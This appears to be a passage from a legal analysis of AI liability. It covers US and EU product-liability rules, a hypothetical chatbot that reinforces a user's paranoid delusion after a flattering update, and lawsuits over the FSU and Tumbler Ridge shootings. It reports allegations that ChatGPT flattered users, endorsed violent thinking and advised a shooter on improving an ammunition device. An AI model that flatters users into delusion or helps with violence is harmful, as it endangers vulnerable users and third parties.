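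Other proposals have taken up parts of the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937). In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) lists a federal product liability framework among its contents. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years. S. 2937 does not mention Section 230. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by her office, Blackburn argues that makers of coffee pots and operators of planes and theme parks all owe a duty of care. Her list mixes goods with services, so it supports a general duty of care better than it supports calling AI a product.

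Some later proposals don't depend on that label. A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley has since joined Senator Chris Murphy on a bill about hacking by AI agents. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield some developers from liability if they disclose enough about their systems.

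### Software as a product in Europe

The 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity, which left it unclear whether software was included. The new directive explicitly includes software. Its preamble, which courts use to interpret it, names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. Software is covered however the customer gets it, including over the internet, so OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software-based service" would not exempt it.

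Under the EU directive, a claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles California's consumer-expectations test and has the same weakness when the public has no settled expectation. Claimants can recover compensation for death, physical injury, damage to private property, loss of private data and medically recognized psychological harm. According to the preamble, psychological harm must affect the victim's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment.

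When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that results. Courts must also look beyond the release date if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, which includes being able to send it updates. A company can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release if it came from an update, or a missing safety update, within the company's control.

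The directive also helps claimants get evidence. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product defective. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that courts may also order companies to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is a significant change in countries with little tradition of disclosure. American courts already give claimants wide access to company documents, which may be why the Senate bill has no equivalent.

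Courts also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction or a breach of relevant safety rules. Once the claimant has established a defect, courts presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company may rebut this presumption.

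### Twenty-seven national laws

A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each parliament then has to pass a law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of 4 December, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

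If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely directly on the directive in a claim against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to seek compensation from the state.

National laws will also differ. Finland denies companies the defence that science could not have revealed the defect, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden propose an easier test for the presumption that applies when proof is difficult, which Reed Smith suggests may conflict with the directive. Compensation for pain and suffering also depends on national law.

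The new rules apply only to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An older chatbot may still be covered, because the preamble treats a substantial modification, whether through an update or continuous learning, as a new product release.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the product directive together with a separate AI Liability Directive. The second covered claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It could have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as job applicants unlawfully rejected by a screening system.

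The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement" between the governments and the Parliament. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made another law unnecessary. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the proposal, objected that dropping it would create legal uncertainty and benefit the largest technology companies.

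The Parliament is divided over whether to try again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member as saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The comparison works better as a defence of the product directive, which already covers exploding chargers. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Socialist member Brando Benifei concentrates on the remaining gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system.

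### Three months with a chatbot

Suppose that in January 2027 a 40-year-old accountant starts to suspect that her employer has bugged her flat. A chatbot agrees with her, stores each suspicion in its memory and helps her find meaning in noises and emails for three months. In the second month, the company releases an update that makes the chatbot more flattering. She spends $8,000 on detection equipment, publicly accuses two colleagues, loses her job and goes into hospital with psychosis. Suppose first that she lives in Ohio and Congress has passed the AI LEAD Act unchanged, and then that she lives in Germany under a law that follows the directive exactly.

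| Issue | Ohio, AI LEAD Act | Germany, EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Illness, distress, lost money, damaged reputation, distorted behaviour | Medically recognized illness and the losses that result from it |
| Defect | Careless design with a reasonable alternative, or an unreasonably dangerous condition | Less safety than the public is entitled to expect |
| When the defect must exist | At sale or distribution | At any time before the product leaves the company's control |
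| Causation | She must prove it, though the court may sometimes infer it | She must prove it, unless a presumption applies |
| Her own conduct | No rule on reducing compensation | The court may reduce or refuse compensation if she was at fault |

Her psychosis counts as harm in both Ohio and Germany, and so do the wages she loses because of it. The $8,000 is harder to recover in Germany if she spent it before she became ill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly notes that the directive does not cover money that an AI agent loses for a customer. If the chatbot had left her frightened and embarrassed but not ill, she would have no claim under the directive. In Ohio she could still claim for emotional distress, or argue that the chatbot had distorted her behaviour.

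The update matters more in Germany. The company runs the chatbot on its own servers and can change it, so it still controls the product, and the court can judge the chatbot as it was in the second month. In Ohio, her lawyers must show a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", which is clearer for a car leaving a factory than for a chatbot. They could argue that the company distributes the chatbot anew with each update or each conversation. If a court instead chose the day she opened her account, the claim would not cover the flattering update.

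Neither text specifies what a company must do once a particular user has revealed that she may be ill. The directive's learning provision comes close, but a chatbot can adapt to her through its memory without learning in the technical sense. A court could treat that memory as a feature that makes the product riskier, but it would still judge the product by the safety that the public at large may expect, not by what this company should have done after reading her messages. The Ohio claim has a similar limit, although she could argue that careful designers would have included a system to detect signs of delusion.

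Causation would probably be the main dispute in both places. The Senate bill lets a court infer that a defect existed and caused the harm when the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. Psychosis ordinarily occurs without any chatbot, so this inference would rarely help her. The directive's presumption of causation for damage typical of a defect is more likely to help if she claims that the chatbot strengthened an existing delusion, because a system that agrees too readily would be expected to do that.

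She could also use the directive's presumption for excessively difficult proof. The preamble's examples include having to explain the inner workings of an AI system or link a medicine to an illness. The second is closer to her problem because, like the Raines, she would struggle to prove what would have happened with a safer chatbot. Accepting a link that is only likely would meaningfully lower the standard of proof in Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced of a fact. It may change little in Ireland, where claimants need only show that something is more likely than not.

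The directive also helps if someone else gets hurt. If the accountant had attacked a colleague, the company could not reduce its liability to him merely because she had contributed to his injuries. He would still have to connect the chatbot's defect to the attack.

### Speech, small developers and past conduct

Both laws face Tone's objection that product liability for words will lead developers to block whole subjects to avoid lawsuits. The American sponsors answer with the finding about expressive speech, but that finding cannot bind a court on a constitutional question. None of the bill's operative provisions exempts ideas or limits claims to features such as memory or age checks. Adding distorted behaviour to the list of harms makes the bill more open to constitutional challenge, because the law has traditionally protected speech that persuades people. The sponsors could strengthen their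 case by turning the finding into a rule that separates a product from the ideas in it, much as Conway did with the Character.AI app.

The preamble to the EU directive makes a similar distinction, excluding information and the content of media files and e-books from the definition of a product. The EU's highest court had come to a similar conclusion under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

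A chatbot company will cite the horseradish case, and a single piece of bad advice from a chatbot may well resemble it. The accountant's better argument is that her complaint is about how the software behaves. If tests showed that it endorsed delusions in thousands of simulated conversations, and that the update had made this more common, she could describe the defect without relying on any one sentence. A newspaper has no comparable tendency, because its text is the same for every reader.

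Small developers also worry about legal costs, and the Senate bill does not exempt them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary, states that the bill prescribes no specific development steps and leaves companies free to innovate, which addresses concerns about regulation better than concerns about legal costs. Small businesses that only use someone else's AI do get some protection, because they can usually leave the case when the developer is solvent and in court.

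The directive exempts free and open-source software that is supplied outside a business. It also lets a small software maker agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not pass the cost of claims on to it. Januschewsky, who is about to test an app of his own, still thinks the new rules matter more than the AI Act to small firms that build software. He notes that claimants no longer have to bear €500 of property damage themselves.

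Unlike the directive, the American bill would also apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) warns that this raises due process concerns. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary restates the rule without defending it. The Supreme Court has often let Congress change civil liability retroactively when the statute is clear, but a developer could fairly object to strict liability for a chatbot it released before the law existed.

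## Firearms: the Florida State University shooting

Product liability is harder to apply when the immediate cause of an injury is another person's crime. On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales and seriously injured five other people. Police detained Phoenix Ikner, a student who had used ChatGPT for months. He has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting* (2026). Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, is suing Ikner and OpenAI, and Florida prosecutors are investigating whether the company committed a crime.

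A gun is the obvious comparison because it is a dangerous tool that someone other than its maker misuses. American law has two rules about guns that favour opposite sides. One, which would help OpenAI, protects the maker because the criminal chose to act. The other, which Joshi has pleaded, makes a supplier liable for giving a gun to someone plainly unfit to have it.

### What Joshi alleges

Joshi's lawyers filed the *Complaint* (Bell, Francis and colleagues, 2026) in federal court on 10 May 2026. They allege that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT, which flattered him, helped with his homework and discussed his loneliness and depression. It advised him to see a therapist, but allegedly gave him a suicide hotline only twice, though he asked about suicide many times. He also discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly answered his questions about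 guns, news coverage of shootings and the campus, and the last of these conversations was on the day of the attack.

Joshi's case depends on reading the conversations together. She argues that any thinking person who had followed them would have seen an attack coming, but that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" and never passed the matter to a human reviewer. Peart and colleagues found that several 2026 models also failed to connect signs of distress when they were scattered.

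OpenAI denies wrongdoing. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports the company's position that ChatGPT did not encourage harm and gave only publicly available information. OpenAI also told reporters that it "proactively shared" information with the police after finding an account it believed to be Ikner's, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. In September 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes two of its arguments, that OpenAI could not have known what Ikner planned and that it had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. Joshi's reply in October dealt with free speech.

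Other people have sued over the same attack. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports a federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. In a state suit quoted by the Miami Herald, Alianna Grant calls ChatGPT "an active participant" and alleges that it built on what Ikner had already told it, adding each warning sign to "a growing profile".

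### If ChatGPT were a person

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the criminal investigation on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors read the chat logs. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). At a press conference, he named the charge as "a principal in first-degree murder" (Gold, *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*).

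His remark compares ChatGPT to an accomplice instead of a gun. Joshi's lawyers make the same comparison when they describe ChatGPT as "co-conspiring" with Ikner, a phrase Waagmeester (2026) used in the headline *Alleged FSU shooter was 'co-conspiring' with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges*. This comparison brings in a much harsher rule, because in Florida someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it.

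But the remark leaves out one of the rule's conditions. Florida's standard jury instructions require the helper to have had a conscious intent that the crime be committed. A librarian who answered a stranger's questions about guns and campus life without suspecting his purpose would not be guilty of murder. Even if ChatGPT were a person, its guilt would depend on what that person knew and wanted. Since it is not a person, prosecutors would have to find the intent among OpenAI's staff, who may never have read Ikner's messages.

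The subpoena is consistent with such a search. Prosecutors asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on cooperating with the police, as well as organization charts and lists of employees. On 27 April, Uthmeier extended the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida students, according to Rinkerman.

Prosecutors could also choose an offence that doesn't require intent to kill. Florida charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over the 1996 ValuJet crash, which killed 110 people. The case ended when the company pleaded no contest to one count of mishandling hazardous waste. Rinkerman also mentions a federal case against Gree over faulty dehumidifiers, though he doesn't equate it with OpenAI's situation. Two executives were sent to prison for 38 and 40 months for their part in keeping the problem from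 the consumer safety regulator. Gree had broken a specific duty to report, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that it intended to cause fires.

Uthmeier may doubt that existing law applies to OpenAI. In September he proposed a statute with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes", as Espy (2026) reports in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. The statute could not apply to the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. He is pursuing a separate civil suit against OpenAI. Voters kept him in office in November, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Uthmeier Defeats Rodriguez To Win Full Term*.

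### Why gun makers rarely pay

A deliberate crime is the classic example of an intervening cause, a later event that can break the chain of causation, though it does not always do so. In *Vining v. Avis* (1977), the rental company had allegedly left a car unattended, with the key in the ignition, in an area known for theft. A thief took the car and crashed it. Florida's highest court let the injured person sue Avis, because a foreseeable crime does not excuse a company whose carelessness made it easier.

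Gun makers mostly won under these ordinary rules. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that they owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court reasoned that a gun passed through distributors, shops, buyers and sometimes thieves before it reached the shooter, and that nobody had shown the makers could realistically have prevented the shootings. A Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against the industry the same year.

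Defending such suits was expensive even for the winners, and dozens of cities had brought them. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, the statute that blocks most suits against gun makers and sellers over other people's crimes. It has exceptions, including these:

- A seller is liable for negligent entrustment, meaning that it supplied a gun to someone it knew or should have known was likely to misuse it.
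- A maker or seller is liable if it knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and this caused the harm.
- A maker is liable for a defect in a gun's design or manufacture. But if someone fired the gun in committing a deliberate crime, the Act treats that crime as the only legal cause.

If Joshi sued the makers of the guns used in the attack, the last exception would defeat her claim even if she proved that a different design would have saved her husband. She can bring a design-defect claim against OpenAI without facing any such bar.

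OpenAI cannot claim this immunity, because the Act covers only firearms, ammunition and their parts, and judges don't extend a statute to software just because the situations are similar. Only a legislature can give OpenAI the same protection. Judges can still apply the older reasoning about intervening causes and remoteness, so OpenAI can use the gun comparison to argue its case in court.

### The seller who should have refused

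Negligent entrustment is much older than the 2005 Act. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man who had been drinking all day bought a rifle at a Florida K-Mart and shot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. Florida's highest court held that a shop can be liable for selling a gun to someone it knows to be drunk. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a Missouri mother had telephoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun anyway, and she killed her father with it. Missouri's highest court held that the 2005 Act blocked an ordinary negligence claim but allowed the entrustment claim.

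Each shop had reason to worry about a particular customer. Knowing only that some buyers are dangerous is usually not enough. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, families argued that selling a military-style rifle to civilians at all was negligent entrustment. Connecticut's highest court rejected that theory in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), but it let the families sue over the rifle's advertising under the exception for violations of marketing laws. The maker's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

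Joshi's entrustment claim is therefore about Ikner, not the public. She alleges that OpenAI could suspend or restrict his account at any time, that his questions violated its usage policies, and that the company knew or should have known he was likely to hurt someone. The count cites no gun case but follows the same pattern as *K-Mart*.

The main obstacle is the rule adopted in the K-Mart decision, which requires that the supplier know, or have "reason to know", of the danger. Legally, "reason to know" is narrower than Joshi's "should have known". A supplier has reason to know of a danger if a reasonable person would infer it from information the supplier already holds, and the supplier need not investigate further. OpenAI's computers received every message from Ikner, but whether a company "holds" information that its software processed and no employee read is a new question, and the claim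 may depend on it.

If scanning conversations for threats gives a developer reason to know that a user is dangerous, companies may decide to scan less, and to delete or encrypt conversations instead. The Prodigy ruling, which prompted Section 230, created a similar incentive. A court could avoid that result by asking what a careful developer would have monitored, but it would then be applying ordinary negligence, and the entrustment rule would add little.

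Joshi's claims are also in tension with each other. The *Complaint* supports its claim that ChatGPT is a product by describing the copies available to the public as uniform and not customized by the manufacturer. But its argument that OpenAI should have cut Ikner off relies on information ChatGPT had stored about him, including a recent religious conversion that it allegedly recalled days before the shooting. Both descriptions can be true, because the same software stores different notes about each user. Still, the entrustment rule developed around guns and cars, and a judge may doubt that access to an account can be handed over in the same sense.

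### What counts as helping

Joshi's lawyers speak of conspiracy, but she has not made a separate claim for aiding and abetting. Recent Supreme Court decisions may explain why. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism statute. The companies knew that the group used their services, and their algorithms recommended its videos to users likely to be interested. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the companies' relationship with the terrorists was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". He compared them to mobile phone companies, which are not accomplices to drug deals arranged by phone.

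*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied this reasoning to guns. Mexico accused American manufacturers of supplying dealers that they knew sold to cartel traffickers. If that amounted to aiding illegal sales, the manufacturers had broken a gun law and lost their immunity. In an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, the Court again ruled unanimously, holding that Mexico had not plausibly alleged such aid. An accomplice must take part in the crime and want to bring it about. Mexico had described companies that knew some of their guns would reach criminals and did too little about it, but it had not identified particular illegal sales that they helped to make.

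Both decisions interpret federal statutes, so they do not bind a court applying Florida law, but they draw on general principles that a Florida court might follow. They also leave open the possibility of liability. Both discuss *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that kept selling morphine to a country doctor in quantities no practice could use, and encouraged him to buy more. Thomas added that a supplier of routine services might be liable if it provided them in an unusual way.

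In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a publisher came much closer to being an accomplice. Paladin had sold a manual for contract killers, and a man who followed it murdered three people. To get an early ruling on its free-speech defence, Paladin conceded that it had intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect Paladin in those circumstances. The court added that a jury could have inferred that intent from the manual itself, which had hardly any other use. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

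ChatGPT's answers may have suited Ikner's purpose better than any page of Paladin's manual, because he could ask about his own situation. But OpenAI's intent is nothing like Paladin's. OpenAI sells a general-purpose system, and its policies forbid what Ikner allegedly did with it. If courts require intent, the accomplice comparison fails against OpenAI, however much ChatGPT helped Ikner.

One claim of this kind has survived against an AI company. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the mother sue Google for aiding and abetting Character Technologies. Rinkerman explains that the mother had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong and that Google knew of it and substantially helped. She cited internal Google reports on the dangers of the model behind the app, and Conway thought these made it plausible that Google actually knew its partner was distributing a defective product. That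 knowledge was held by human researchers and concerned another company's product, whereas Joshi would need to show knowledge of one user's plan.

### Where ChatGPT differs from a gun

Unlike a gun, ChatGPT allegedly answered Ikner's questions for months. Joshi also uses this to try to get around Section 230, contrasting ChatGPT's "direct and active communications" with a passive store of other people's information. The same contrast would help her distinguish *Taamneh*, where passivity protected the platforms. But answering questions is a weak ground for liability by itself, because search engines and shop assistants do it too. If OpenAI is right that Ikner could have found the same facts elsewhere, the answers may not have changed what happened.

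Encouragement would matter more, because a gun may embolden the person who carries it but can't give them reasons for violence. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT endorsed Ikner's delusions and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged him. The logs should show what ChatGPT wrote but, as in the Raines' case, not what Ikner would have done without it.

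A gun fires for whoever pulls the trigger, unless it has a lock that recognizes the owner. No lock can stop an owner from committing murder while still letting him hunt. OpenAI, however, trains its models to refuse some requests, so a jury can ask whether it was careless in choosing which ones. The models' ability to refuse is a better basis for a design-defect claim than any similarity between a model and an accomplice.

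The largest difference is that OpenAI receives each message, generates each reply on its own computers and can close an account in seconds, while a gun manufacturer learns nothing about a gun after selling it and cannot disable it. Both of the reasons in *Hamilton* for finding no duty of care therefore favor finding one here. No distributor, shop or thief stood between OpenAI and Ikner, and the company could have intervened, at least in principle.

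OpenAI's continuing control over its service weakens its comparison with a gun maker. The interactivity of ChatGPT has little to do with this. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical settings that anyone can download and run on their own machine. Such a model answers, flatters and refuses much as ChatGPT does, but its developer cannot see or stop the conversations. The comparison with a gun maker works well for that developer, and the entrustment claim would fail for the same reason it usually fails against manufacturers.

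OpenAI has a serious answer, which is that controlling ChatGPT does not let it foresee which users will turn violent. K-Mart's clerk had one drunk man in front of him, while OpenAI would have to pick out dangerous users from a large number of innocent ones. Guns have lawful uses such as hunting and sport shooting, but a general-purpose model has far more, and most people who ask about guns or school shootings are students, novelists, worried parents or gun owners. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of ChatGPT's billion users are planning an attack. A detector that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would flag about a million people, of whom only 990 were dangerous.

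These figures are a strong argument against reporting every flagged user to the police, a problem that the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada has made urgent. They are less persuasive against milder steps. A gun shop can only sell or refuse, while a developer can decline one question, stop discussing weapons with one user, or have a person read the conversation before deciding. A novelist who is wrongly refused an answer loses a few minutes. The less a precaution burdens innocent users, the less certain OpenAI had to be about Ikner before taking it. Joshi's best argument is that ChatGPT should have stopped answering some questions from a user with Ikner's history. That argument does not require anyone to have predicted the date or place of the shooting.

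### Immunity for the largest disasters

Some legislators have proposed shielding AI developers from liability. The best-known proposal is Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. It would protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply if a criminal used a model to build a weapon of mass destruction, or if a model acted by itself in a way that would be criminal for a human. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports.

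Like the gun statute, the Illinois bill would stop victims from suing a company over someone else's crime, though this resemblance does not show that the drafters copied the statute. The bill would require more of the companies it protects, since gun makers get immunity without publishing anything about safety. It would also limit victims' claims more. The gun statute leaves a careless seller liable for negligent entrustment, whereas a developer that met the bill's conditions would be immune from claims of mere carelessness, including one like Joshi's.

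Such a law would not affect Joshi even if Florida had one, because the two deaths in the attack fall below its threshold. A developer could be liable for carelessness that contributed to two deaths but not for carelessness that contributed to two hundred. Supporters can defend the threshold by arguing that a single disaster might bankrupt any company and that insurers may refuse to cover it. Congress accepted a similar argument for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law limits what a reactor's operator must pay, but it also requires the industry to fund compensation for victims, whereas the Illinois bill provides for safety reports and no compensation.

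In its original form, California's Senate Bill 813, proposed in 2025, would have let a developer use a private standards body's certification of its model as a defence in injury suits. The defence would have depended on precautions that an outsider had examined, and it would have applied regardless of how many people were hurt. It is less like gun-maker immunity than like regulatory approval, which some courts accept as a defence for makers of medical devices.

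## Therapists: Tumbler Ridge and the laws on AI therapy

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

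A therapist who heard such things from a patient might have had a legal duty to protect the people in danger. Plaintiffs suing over the shooting accuse OpenAI of negligence for staying silent, and the therapist's duty is the closest precedent. It is also the precedent least likely to be undermined by a chatbot's interactivity, because therapists too respond to what each patient says, adapt to that patient and try to change how the patient thinks. The comparison with a chatbot company could still fail for other reasons.

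### The ban and the lawsuits

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators then read the conversations, found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Their superiors overruled them, they allege, and the company only closed the account. In the newest complaints, the plaintiffs blame the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane. OpenAI calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision.

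OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for a police report, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*). Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (Michigan Public, 2026).

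The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with severe brain injuries, sued in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March (Fortune, 2026). They replaced that claim with an American one in April, when seven families sued there (Futurism). Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in San Francisco on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

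The province filed its own suit on 21 September. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province, too, accuses the company's leaders of rejecting a staff recommendation to notify the police. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to show the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

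OpenAI wants the American court to dismiss the cases so that Canadian courts can hear them. Its main reason, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), is that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who know what happened are in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel them to testify. The company adds that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This suggests OpenAI will argue that other institutions also missed their chance to stop the shooter. A dismissal on these grounds would not decide whether OpenAI was careless, but it would matter to the families because Canada's Supreme Court has capped compensation for pain and suffering since 1978.

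OpenAI's motion also disputes the comparison with therapists. A less heavily redacted version became public in December. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI denies having a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. OpenAI also told the court in the Florida State University case that it had no duty to warn.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's ChatGPT logs, over OpenAI's objections (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The magazine Mother Jones had already reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her how to improve it. OpenAI answers that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional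 help more than 500 times. Those totals don't show how many dangerous requests it granted. The plaintiffs can also use the 500 suggestions against OpenAI, as the Raines can with the 100 referrals in their case.

### The duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational and promised to keep away from her. The woman was Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her family, and in October Poddar killed her.

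In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's highest court ruled that her parents could pursue a claim against the therapists. The duty that grew out of the case has four parts:

- Special relationship: people generally have no duty to control someone else or to warn that person's victims. A therapist's relationship with a patient creates an exception.
- Serious threat: the duty begins when the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence.
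- Identifiable victim: the therapist must be able to tell who is in danger. Poddar hadn't named Tarasoff, but his psychologist could easily have worked out whom he meant.
- Reasonable protection: the therapist must take reasonable steps, which may include warning the victim or calling the police.

The judges knew that this would weaken confidentiality. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," they wrote.

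California's legislature later narrowed the rule. A therapist there is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty of this kind, 17 that merely allow therapists to disclose threats, and four that have recognized neither.

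### From a therapist's office to a flagged account

The special relationship is the hardest element for the plaintiffs to establish. Colin Doyle, a professor at LMU Loyola Law School, told CBC News that the American legal system generally "disfavors" making a company responsible for the independent actions of others. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court applying California law held that a social network owed no duty to a user who died after buying drugs from someone he had met on it. Unlike that network, which only carried messages between users, ChatGPT writes its own. According to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar "mental health counseling and pseudo-therapy".

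But counselling someone isn't enough to create the duty. A friend who listens to a troubled person every night for a year does much of what a therapist does, but the law doesn't normally make the friend liable for staying silent. Therapists agree to treat the patient and claim the skill to do it, whereas OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional help. The plaintiffs' better argument is that OpenAI, unlike the friend, runs a system for detecting threats, employs people to assess them and can cut a user off.

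The families don't need a special relationship for every claim. Someone whose own conduct makes an attack more likely can owe the victims a duty of ordinary care, much as Conway held in *Garcia* that releasing the app created a duty. If ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar improve a weapon, the families can sue over that help. *Tarasoff* matters for their separate claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

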